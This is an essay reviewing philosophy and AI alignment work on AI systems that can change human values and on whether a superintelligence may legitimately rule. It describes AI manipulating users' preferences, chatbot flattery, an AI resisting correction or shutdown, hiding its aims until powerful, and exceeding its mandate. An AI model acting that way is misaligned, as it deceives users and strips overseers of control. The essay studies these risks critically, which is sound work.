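The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that people can still choose rationally when a choice might change their values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) begins with his own struggle, over more than a decade, to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. Cheragh, another of the book's examples, could write the novel she has been planning for five years, but doing so would raise her literary standards until the novel no longer met them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

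Pettigrew's answer is that a person decides on behalf of all the selves who make up that person, as a chairman acts for a group. For each possible future, the person takes the value that each self *in that future* would put on it, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the results. They then multiply each total by the probability they now assign to that future.

The words "in that future" change the calculation in the courtyard example. If the AI builds the houses, the courtyard-loving self never exists, so its low opinion of houses is not counted. The present and later selves both rate the future with houses at 10. The courtyards still score 12 − 8w, so the houses win whenever w is above 0.25, compared with 0.625 in the first calculation. The rule that counted only the resulting people's satisfaction is the special case in which w is zero.

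No formula sets the weight w. Pettigrew thinks that people must give each of their selves at least some weight, unless that self has morally abhorrent values. They might owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them. They are permitted to give less weight to a self they hardly recognise, but they don't have to.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the rule to governments. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would afterwards judge themselves better off, given full information, time to reflect and no irrational biases. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a nudge can pass this test by changing what people value. For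 example, a government might nudge someone who prefers a childless life into adopting, and he might then come to love the child and be glad of the nudge.

Asking someone both before and after the change doesn't always help. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a man values life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. If he adopts, he will value life as a parent at 12 and a childless life at 8. He prefers parenthood before and after, yet adopting takes him from a life he would have valued at 120 to one he values at 12. If Pettigrew's rule gives three quarters of the weight to the present self, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, so under this rule the government shouldn't nudge him to adopt.

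The rule does less well with the man who comes to love his child. In Pettigrew's example, he values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12 at the start, and at 128 and 4 after he adopts. With the same weights, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless. The new test therefore approves the same nudge that the old test had seemed wrong to approve. Adopting would score lower than staying childless only if the present self had more than about 97% of the weight.

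The strength of the new father's attachment decides the case. That may be acceptable when the attachment is a parent's love for a child. But an AI that could produce strong attachments at will could get almost any change approved, unless people gave very little weight to unfamiliar later selves. Pettigrew suggests that governments could infer these weights from what people say and how they have chosen in the past, though he grants that many people have never settled on any. An AI that shapes people's values could also shape these weights.

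The verdict can also depend on how finely the chooser describes the future. In Pettigrew's main example, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting scores 1 if the chooser considers only whether he becomes her parent. If he also separates the futures in which Sophie is an introvert from those in which she is an extrovert, and allows for his tastes shifting as he learns which she is, adopting scores 0 and not adopting still scores 1, so the decision reverses. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the chooser's selves will ever care about. This is already demanding for one decision about one child, and an AI planning a town would have to do it for every self that every resident might become.

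### When the AI can change the scorer

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of an AI that can affect the values of the people it serves. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes an action a in a state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R scores the step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

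Carroll and colleagues replaced the fixed function with a family of functions R_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person might be in. A cognitive state covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that the world moves to s′ *and the person to* θ′ when the AI takes action a. The same action can therefore change the world and also change the person who scores it.

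In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rather never see them, even if he were to become a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. If the AI maximizes the sum of these scores over more than two steps, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

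No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs, so a designer has to decide whose standards to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice.

| Definition of alignment | Who scores the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the person as they are then | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores every earlier self, so almost any influence can pay |
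| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in old values or leave the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | At each moment, the person as they are then, but the AI may not alter how their values develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do |
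| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still permits some manipulation |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto on anything worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

Extrapolated volition belongs under "privileged reward" in this scheme. Carroll and colleagues don't object to it if the designer picks values that lead to good behaviour, but they think this is hard in complex settings. An AI can produce odd results even when it pursues good values. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial values makes him a poet and then keeps encouraging him to stay one, even though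 he loses 10 points per step by the values he now has.

Their main result is that all eight definitions either encourage influence that people may not want or are too cautious to be very useful. The examples are very simple, but one example is enough to show that a definition can fail. The examples do not show how often the definitions would fail in practice, or rule out a better ninth definition. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible values and how those values change, so the difficulty would remain even if an AI understood people perfectly.

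Long and short planning horizons can both cause trouble when an AI can change its users' values. In a simple class of cases, with a single irreversible change of values, real-time reward provably always favours making the change if the AI looks far enough ahead and the changed person would be easier to satisfy in the long run. A shorter horizon may reduce this risk, but an AI that plans one step at a time doesn't account for later harm, such as when clickbait wins a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait, because immediate clicks had been a poor guide to what users would value over time. But a longer horizon also gives a system more opportunity to change its users.

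Carroll and colleagues argue that some current training methods already resemble the riskier rows of the table. A recommender that maximises clicks over time comes close to using real-time reward. In chatbot training, people often compare answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward, so they can prefer an answer because it flatters them or hides information. Carroll and colleagues note that documented cases of flattery in chatbots and clickbait in recommenders are consistent with their analysis. These parallels depend on simplifying assumptions, and the behaviour could have other explanations.

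### What would it mean for an authority to do nothing?

The last definition in the table, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal and the most protective. It lets the AI act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of inaction. Suppose that in the courtyard example the town will get houses unless the AI intervenes. The AI may not build courtyards, because the present self rates them at 4 and houses at 10. If the town will instead get courtyards unless the AI intervenes, the AI may not build houses, because the later self rates them at 2 and courtyards at 12. In both cases, the town gets what it would have got without the AI.

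"Whatever would have happened anyway" has a fairly clear meaning for an assistant that a person can switch off. It is much less clear for an AI that already writes the town's rules. If that AI stopped acting, the rules might lapse or stay frozen as they were, and either would change the residents. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they recommend more caution where it is especially hard. Their advice applies strongly to an AI with authority over the conditions of life, for which inaction is extremely hard to define.

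Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose that Bob is a pupil who dislikes music lessons but would come to love them. The rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would now want the AI to influence him. The difference has to come from something outside the model, perhaps from what people want to want. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and who could bring this about by spending time with a certain friend. A change that Giang seeks for himself seems more his own than one that an AI secretly arranges. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such wishes, and they suggest adding one. Yudkowsky included such wishes from the start, when he asked what people would want if they were more the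 people they wished they were.

More recent work focuses on which changes an AI should respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements changed over several sessions. Two groups became more consistent and relied on fewer features of each case over time. They may have stopped considering all the information, in which case an AI should arguably learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. The pattern in the answers is the same either way, so the AI would need to know why the answers changed.

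*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the concern to whole societies. Designers can freeze values by choosing a fixed set as the target, or by having a personal assistant treat a user's current preferences as final. The paper also describes how a system's recommendations can contaminate its later training data, which makes people more alike and serves them less well. This could remove much of the disagreement in a population under a single AI, including disagreement that might otherwise show the AI was wrong.

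*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that has shaped what they want. A survey of the courtyard residents after ten years would have the same problem, because they would report being happy whether they had grown to like company or the AI had steadily removed every reason to prefer privacy. Determining which had happened would require a record of what the AI did and what it expected to happen, and in a town the AI runs, the AI would probably keep that record.

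## Political philosophy on whether good intentions justify rule

Suppose the AI that runs the town keeps an honest record showing that it chose the courtyards for good reasons and manipulated nobody. A resident could still ask who put it in charge. Theories of choice don't answer that, because they are about how a planner who already has power should use it. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone may hold such power at all, mostly with kings and experts in mind, and a few have recently considered machines.

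### What a guardian could do for people

Some problems last even though everyone involved would be better off without them. Suppose ten countries share a fishing ground, and each must decide whether to send out another fleet. Each new fleet would earn its own country $10 million a year but would thin the stock, costing all ten countries $2 million each. A country therefore gains $8 million by sending its fleet, whatever the others do. But if all ten send one, each earns $10 million and loses $20 million, leaving it $10 million worse off than if none had. The governments can all understand this and still send their fleets.

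A power above all ten countries could forbid the extra fleets. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to stop any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of the world it governs. He argues that a good singleton would solve some coordination problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level, but grants that a singleton could also be bad or neutral. It need not be an AI, since a world democracy or a world tyranny would also qualify. The ten countries could also manage with a treaty if they had some way to enforce it. One problem with a singleton is that its power to stop every threat would let a bad one stop people from removing it.

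The danger of catastrophe makes the case more urgent, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone, as countries can learn from ruining a fishing ground. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that such a mistake was becoming easier to make, since growing computer power would let less and less skilled teams create a dangerous AI by accident. He guessed that people would want a friendly system to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of humanity's work to people.

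The idea that those who know best should rule is much older than AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a modern version, on which political institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. A ruler that demonstrably produces better outcomes than anyone else would then have a claim to rule. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, calls this the strongest case for rule by AI but doubts that it succeeds. The philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that voters know so little that restricting political participation is justified. If that argument works at all, it supports rule by a superintelligence more strongly than rule by any group of well-informed humans.

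### An alien gift

Yudkowsky wanted protection from catastrophe without a ruler. One advantage he sees in extrapolated volition is that humanity never turns its destiny over to "an external god, even a humane external god". But he adds that such a god would be better than being dead, and he keeps "Applied Theology" as an option in case extrapolated volition doesn't work out. So he strongly prefers not to be ruled by a god, but a bad enough emergency could outweigh that preference.

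He thought his own system would not be external in this way, because it would take its direction from human minds. He objected to direct voting only because people's decisions so often conflict with what they would want on reflection. As people grew wiser, he thought, that conflict would shrink and their votes would begin to determine what the system does.

Samantha Atkins, an early reader whose questions Yudkowsky printed and answered, objected that the system, whether or not it counted as a parent, would be a solution from outside humanity, an alien "gift" to fix what people could not. She asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself until it could look after its own problems. Yudkowsky replied that the system would not rule forever, but would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He added that its programmers and donors were human and intended the repairs, so humanity would be solving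 its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level".

The answer about programmers and donors is weak. If three villagers hire a warlord to end a feud, the village has not settled its own feud, even though the three live there and meant well. The answer about breathing space is better, since people accept temporary guardians, but somebody has to decide when the guardianship ends. An ordinary guardian's power over a child ends on a birthday that the guardian cannot change. In this scheme, the system that measures the gap between people's votes and their considered wishes would also decide when they no longer needed a guardian.

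The programmers' power to halt the project, either themselves or through the Last Judge, is similarly limited. Yudkowsky expects them at some point to set the AI "irrevocably in motion" and keep no special role. They could therefore stop the AI only before it had authority. After that, it would stop only if it worked out that humanity's extrapolated wishes were for it to stop.

Another reader, Christian Rovner, worried that the scheme could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky conceded that if humanity split 80% to 20%, the majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the first version, saying that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He argued that a collective system could later turn itself into one that leaves each individual alone, but a system that began with separate individuals could never rewrite its own basic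 rules. He also denied that the system would have any moral authority. If it disagreed with him, he would have no obligation to change his mind, though he would not be free to stop it.

### Kind masters

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that people ruled by an AI would be slaves, however kindly it treated them. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers gained control, people would survive at their sufferance and might be kept as pets if they were lucky. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, later said that people should want to be the family pet. Sparrow accepts that pets can live comfortably but argues that people should still refuse to become them.

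He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, where "republican" means a tradition of thought and not the American party. Pettit defines domination as a matter of degree: one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, *as they judge them*. A horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose goes where it likes, but in Pettit's view it isn't free, because the rider can pick up the reins at any time. A tax law in a working democracy interferes with people, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest it.

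The philosopher Morgan Luck reconstructs the argument step by step in a reply, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*. With Pettit's definition written in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and nothing under their control would force it to respect their interests as they see them.
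5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people and make them unfree.
6. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The argument does not refer to the AI's motives. An obvious objection is that it should, because a friendly AI tracks people's interests and so its power isn't arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Two towns might have equally good buses. In one, the council improves a route when residents complain because it will lose the next election if it doesn't. In the other, an AI improves the route because it is fond of the residents. If the AI stopped being fond of them, they would have no way to make it improve a route, while residents of the first town could still vote the council out. Pettit adds that someone who overrides your view of your own interests dominates you, even if their view is better,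 because they act on their judgment and not yours.

### The AI as a civil servant

A reply that Sparrow finds more attractive is that the AI could leave the judgments to people and only carry out what they decide. He agrees that people can often use AI simply as a tool, but he thinks that government power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government has to give citizens reasons they accept, and that citizens have to be able to check its power when they don't accept them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow the government. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could outwit any such attempt, so it would obey people only as long as it chose to.

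The idea of "what people decide" is also problematic. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) examine software that summarises the opinions of large groups. They argue that a population has no pre-existing collective will to measure, because what it appears to want depends partly on how it is asked. An opinion poll offers fixed answers to a small sample and treats that sample as representative of the public. The discussion platform Polis has participants write statements and vote on each other's, then identifies statements that otherwise dissimilar people support. The two methods could produce different accounts of opinion in the same town without either being wrong.

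An AI that carries out the will of eight billion people would have to choose a procedure for summarizing their views, and that choice would settle some of the questions it was supposed to leave to people. Revel and Pénigaud want these summaries to help people explore what they think, and they warn against making them binding. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single citizen and then decides who should run the country. A modern system could interview everybody and still make the final decision itself. Their argument doesn't apply to every decision. If a council votes by a known rule to close a street on Sunday, an AI can close the street without interpreting anyone's will.

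### A machine that could never turn on people

Suppose instead that engineers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks that people would be unfree, since the machine could destroy them *if* it wanted to. They would be safe from its whims only if it were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. Locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes in its idea of people's interests.

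His doubt about agency would also apply to most people. As Luck points out, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they aren't agents. The worry about permanent mistakes is more serious. A machine that can never change its aims will also keep any wrong ones, which makes the guarantee less attractive even if engineers can provide it.

Defining domination by what an agent could do if it wanted to also causes problems when applied to human governments. In most democracies, the army could seize power if enough officers wished to, and citizens could do little about it at first. Read strictly, the definition implies that the army dominates every citizen. A republican can answer that a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of people, many of whom would refuse, whereas a superintelligence with its own machines might need nobody. This is a good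 answer, but it makes domination depend on how hard it would be to abuse power. Pettit says that freedom from domination comes in degrees. If it does, the argument against an AI is stronger the less the AI depends on people's cooperation.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test of freedom, which citizens pass if they can look each other in the eye without bowing or flattering. People under a superintelligence would have reason to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. But the test relies on people judging their own status accurately. An AI with a warm and modest manner could make people feel like its equals without giving up any of its power, so passing the test would be weak evidence that they are free.

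He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider doing AI research at all. He suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook domination partly because their funders already have great power over the users of their products. That may explain the omission, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. He also accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pet, provided they recognise this as a threat and not a promise. Like Yudkowsky, he makes an exception for emergencies. They disagree mainly about how bad it would be to live under such an AI, and so about how bad the alternative must be to justify it.

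### Would the same argument make God unwelcome?

Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. He borrows Richard Swinburne's minimal, philosophical idea of God as an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. This God may never have intervened in the world, but could. God's goodness doesn't remove the domination, any more than the AI's friendliness did, because humans cannot overthrow God or look God in the eye as equals. Someone who accepts every step of the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks that the many people who hope God does exist, including some who doubt it, must reject one of the premises.

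Luck suggests rejecting the claim that people should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. In his example, humanity builds a friendly AI that cannot act against human interests. The technologies it makes possible slowly corrupt people, despite its efforts. To protect their luxury, they attack every alien civilisation that might develop a rival AI, and in time they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In a second version, the AI *can* act against human interests when that is right, and it stops the attack. Only the second AI dominates people, but Luck thinks the second future is plainly better.

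He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as is compatible with having a dominator that intervenes only when intervening is right. Such a dominator would also count the lost freedom as a reason against intervening. It would stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly. Parents are also his everyday example of dominators. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents must have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would also destroy much of the care and intimacy that children need. She asks only that society choose the least dominating arrangement that still provides that care and intimacy.

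### Where the parallel weakens

The comparison with God depends on what "arbitrary" means. If power is arbitrary whenever the people under it cannot control it, then God dominates everyone and the parallel holds. But if power is arbitrary only when nothing forces it to respect people's interests, God's nature might keep God's power from being arbitrary. In Swinburne's account, God always does the best action because God knows which it is and is free of irrational influences. Sparrow asked for an AI that *could not* betray people, and a perfectly good God comes much closer to meeting that demand than an AI does. An AI gets its motives from its builders and its training, and knowing what is best would not by itself make it act that way.

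Nobody has to decide whether to create God, and a person can wish for a perfectly good ruler of the universe without thinking that a company should try to build one. Luck imagines a distant alien civilisation that is wise, kind and strong enough to interfere, and finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. That wish may be suspect, but it doesn't follow that we should invite the civilisation to interfere.

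The story about the aliens is more persuasive because humanity in it has become so corrupt that no human institution would stop the attack. But the victims are outsiders, and republicans have never thought that freedom includes a right to exterminate other people. An AI that prevents murder is easier to defend than one that stops people from living as they like. Readers also know from the story that the AI is right. The people in it would know only that a machine had overruled them for what it called their moral corruption, and a mistaken machine might give the same explanation.

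Even a very reliable guardian could be wrong in most of its interventions. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 is monstrous, and an AI stops every monstrous plan but also wrongly stops 1% of the others. For every 1,000 plans, about ten of its eleven interventions would be mistakes. These figures are invented, and a superintelligence might err far less often. Saving the aliens might also be worth ten mistakes. But people who can neither check nor reverse its interventions would have no way to find out how often it errs.

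The comparison with parents doesn't fill this gap, because parents' power shrinks as a child grows, the law limits it, and a court can take the child away. Luck notes that adults lack the vulnerability that helps to justify parental power. He does not claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves, and he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator. Luck shows that domination need not be the worst outcome, which Sparrow partly concedes anyway, but he gives people no way to tell whether a particular machine deserves the power.

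### What a good record can justify

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. Rost describes this as the *service conception* of authority. People need not understand how the authority reached its directives, as long as they can judge how well it has done.

A hypothetical AI manages flood warnings in a river valley. Farmers there already have good reason not to drown and not to abandon their animals needlessly. For thirty years, those who left when the AI told them to have done better than those who trusted their own judgment, and better than farmers in a similar valley without it. On Raz's view, the AI has a real claim to be obeyed when it orders an evacuation. It has earned no authority over the valley's schools, because its record covers only floods.

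The record is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than it seems. An AI with a one-in-fifty chance of failing catastrophically each year would still have about a 55% chance of going thirty years without a catastrophe. Even if the yearly risk were one in ten, that chance would be 4%. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, but a system that was waiting until it had enough power to act differently could have a perfect record until then.

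Rost's deeper concern is that Raz's test becomes harder to apply as the AI's power grows, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Once the AI manages every river, redesigns the riverside towns and runs the gauges, no similar valley remains for comparison. The AI would also understand the measures people use to judge it and could shape them. People might then try to check whether the measures still capture what they care about, but perhaps only the AI could do that. The service conception is thus most useful for narrow authority with visible results and least useful for the broad power a singleton would have.

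Even a perfect record might not give someone the right to rule. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly which drug would help you and still have no right to make you take it. Expertise can still support a case for giving orders, and that case is strongest when nearly everyone shares the same aim and differs only in knowledge, as in a flood. When residents disagree about what their town is for, knowing more doesn't give the expert a larger say.

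The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised the ancient idea of *guardianship*, or rule by a class of people with superior knowledge and virtue. According to Rost, Dahl argued that such rule demands more of both than any human group has shown. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, but its virtue would still be in question, and virtue is harder to examine from outside. Estlund's argument would still apply, but critics who rejected guardians only because humans are ignorant would need a new one.

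There is also some reason to doubt that one very capable mind would always know best. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that groups of people who think differently can reach better decisions than individual experts. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) describes such diversity as a way to detect errors, since one person notices a safety risk where another notices an injustice. Takahashi proposes that AI help people understand one another instead of acting as a "sovereign optimizer". But his paper is a theoretical proposal, and, as Rost observes, Landemore's argument compares human groups with human experts. It may not hold when the expert differs from the group far more than the group's members differ from one another.

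### Six conditions for rule by a superintelligence

Rost combines many of these concerns in one test. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Humans can suspend, replace or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it periodically. He assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then asks whether the AI would meet six conditions, each of which he considers necessary. For each condition, he compares the AI with human institutions that have struggled to meet it.

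| Condition | Human comparison | Verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A secret risk-scoring tool in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
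| Limits on scope | National parliaments' power to object to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure *structural* if it remains however engineers implement the arrangement. Resilience fails because a single AI is a single point of failure, though he thinks several AIs checking one another might help. Limits on scope fail because good performance creates pressure to expand the AI's role. Legislatures may hand over one more task at a time, each by a proper vote. In a crisis, the AI may exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards. It may also follow a problem across an unclear boundary, as when treaty monitoring leads into energy policy. He suggests firm constitutional limits, crisis rules written in advance and an independent body to rule on boundaries.

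On legitimacy, he asks how a ruler can justify itself to people who cannot follow its reasons, which is partly a question about what explanations governments owe. On non-domination, he asks what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are. The usual republican remedy of reforming the institution or replacing its officials doesn't help when the domination comes from the gap in ability.

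Shutdown is almost as difficult. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days. A Roman dictator had a six-month limit, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered politically if he had refused. Rost argues that these pressures would have little effect on a superintelligence. It would accept shutdown only if it had the right values, if its design made resistance impossible, or if it were too weak to resist, which would contradict the assumption that it is superintelligent. He allows that it might reason its way to accepting correction because it valued people's trust.

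He also expects the safeguards to fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time, so one check can make up for weakness in another. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers being able to judge its performance for themselves, and if they lose that ability, all the checks fail at once. This is the most useful idea in the framework because it also applies to much weaker systems. A city whose engineers, auditors and judges all rely on the same software to assess its traffic AI has fewer independent checks than it appears to.

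### Do rulers and ruled need similar minds?

The framework rests on a premise that Rost calls *cognitive comparability*. He claims that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. As support, he points out that citizens must be able to follow a government's justifications in John Rawls's theory, recognise arbitrary interference in Pettit's, and assess an authority's record in Raz's. These examples show that all three theories need citizens with some ability to judge their rulers.

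It doesn't show that they need similar minds. A shopkeeper can tell whether a locksmith has fixed the door without knowing how to fix it, and checking the solution to a puzzle is often far easier than finding it. Citizens also divide the work, with auditors, journalists and opposition parties each examining a part. Rost reaches the stronger conclusion by assuming that a superintelligence would owe its advantage to mental operations that humans cannot perform. Much of that advantage might instead come from speed, memory and breadth, in which case people could follow any single decision given enough time. He concedes that his verdict on legitimacy would change substantially if the only problem were a lack of tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning.

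Rost's conclusion also depends partly on his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the usual safeguards, so it follows almost automatically that those safeguards fail under a radical gap. Whether a given superintelligence would create such a gap, and in which areas of government, is a factual question that the definition cannot settle. Rost anticipates the objection that his conclusion is built into his argument, and replies that his six conditions yield mixed results when applied to existing institutions. This shows that the conditions distinguish between human institutions, but it is not evidence about minds much more capable than human ones.

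### Refusing, limiting or dividing the power

Some recent writers would avoid the problem by not creating an AI ruler. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action against uncontrolled development of superintelligence. Others argue that building a superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would wrong everybody who had no say. This objection applies even to a perfectly benevolent system, since its builders would have imposed it. The objection would be much weaker if people could meaningfully consent and later withdraw their consent.

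The law offers another way to control AI. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) considers whether AI systems should become legal persons, able to hold rights and duties as companies do. He thinks most states could grant this status but none has to, and that all should refuse for now. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Politicians could similarly shift blame to an AI that held public office. For superintelligence, Chesterman suggests that legal status may depend less on how sophisticated machines become than on whether humanity preserves its "moral and institutional sovereignty". However, a state could deny an AI legal status and still come to depend on it completely.

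Fiduciary theories of government come closest to allowing an AI limited authority. They treat a ruler as a kind of trustee, whose power comes from a duty to serve people who may never have chosen that ruler. This seems to suit a benevolent AI well, but the people it serves must be able to judge its work and revoke its power. Rost suggests confining any such AI to areas where people can assess the results and dividing power among several systems.

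Dividing power among several AIs might reduce the risk that one faulty system causes a catastrophe, but it does less for freedom than it seems to. If three AIs watch one another and no human can overrule them when they agree, people have three masters instead of one. Human constitutions also make officials check one another, but voters can remove at least some of those officials, and the officials are citizens who must live under the laws they make. For several AIs to protect people from domination, people would need a way to make one AI act on a complaint against another, and to replace it if it refused.

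## Legal and political theory on what the governed must understand

A resident who complains about an AI has to be able to say what it did wrong. She can point to a published rule it broke, but if the AI has published nothing and explains nothing, she can say only that she dislikes the result. Legal philosophers discuss this problem under the heading of the *rule of law*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) says this ideal requires people in authority to act within a framework of established public norms rather than simply on their own preferences. The ideal covers both rules that people can plan by and a fair hearing when a decision goes against them, so an AI that published excellent rules could still fall short by not giving people a proper hearing.

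### Rules that work like gravity

*Free to Optimize* uses two examples to argue for legible rules. Courts follow precedent so that people can plan, and engineers can make use of gravity because it doesn't change to suit anyone's needs. A commenter said that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made the argument first. Hayek wrote in 1960, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he was hardly subject to another person's will if he could use that person's rules "as I might use my knowledge of a law of nature". The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had earlier thought that secure expectations join the separate moments of a life into a whole. Joseph Raz thought that predictable law treats people as capable of planning their future.

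The comparison with gravity omits Hayek's condition that the rule-maker must know neither that a particular person exists nor how the rule will affect that person's plans. A parliament that taxes sugar meets this condition for nearly everyone, but a superintelligence might not meet it for anyone. Suppose it must choose between two sugar taxes equally good for public health, and it foresees that one will bankrupt a baker called Ruth and the other her competitor. Its choice of tax also decides which baker fails, although the text of the law names neither of them. The AI could choose by lot or avoid forecasting effects on individuals, but Ruth would have trouble confirming that it had.

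An AI's superior knowledge also weakens one traditional argument for having rules. Hayek thought general rules make up for a government's ignorance of particular circumstances. Plato thought rules were a poor substitute for a wise ruler's insight, and a superintelligence might be the first ruler wise enough for that to be true. The best remaining argument for binding it to rules is that people need them to plan.

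### A small set of background rules

In his 2004 essay on extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky set three conditions for what he called a "Nice Place to Live". The AI should choose a small set of universal background rules rather than optimise every detail of people's lives. The rules should work in ways people can understand, predict and manipulate. People should be able to learn all of them in a reasonable time. He thought such a world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system. In *Reply to Two Visions Of Heritage*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any more.

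He uses "rules" to mean apparent behaviours of nature, not regulations. His example of an existing rule is that people age, grow weaker and sicker, slowly lose neurons and die, which is the opposite of what he would prefer. People have always understood this rule and planned careers and families around it, so a rule can be easy to understand without being good. But a better rule could be just as easy to understand. A family could plan around "people stop ageing at thirty" without knowing any of the biology. In cases like this, people need to understand only the rule, not the process that produced it.

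Unlike laws, these background rules would be impossible to break. A driver can exceed the speed limit to reach a hospital and argue afterwards that the limit should not have applied. The Sysop would return an error message, and the driver could not speed. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller valued law partly because it treats people as responsible agents who can understand rules and follow them. People would not exercise that ability in a world where forbidden acts are impossible. Preventing every murder might be worth the loss, but people sometimes learn that a law is bad by watching decent people break it, and they could no longer do so.

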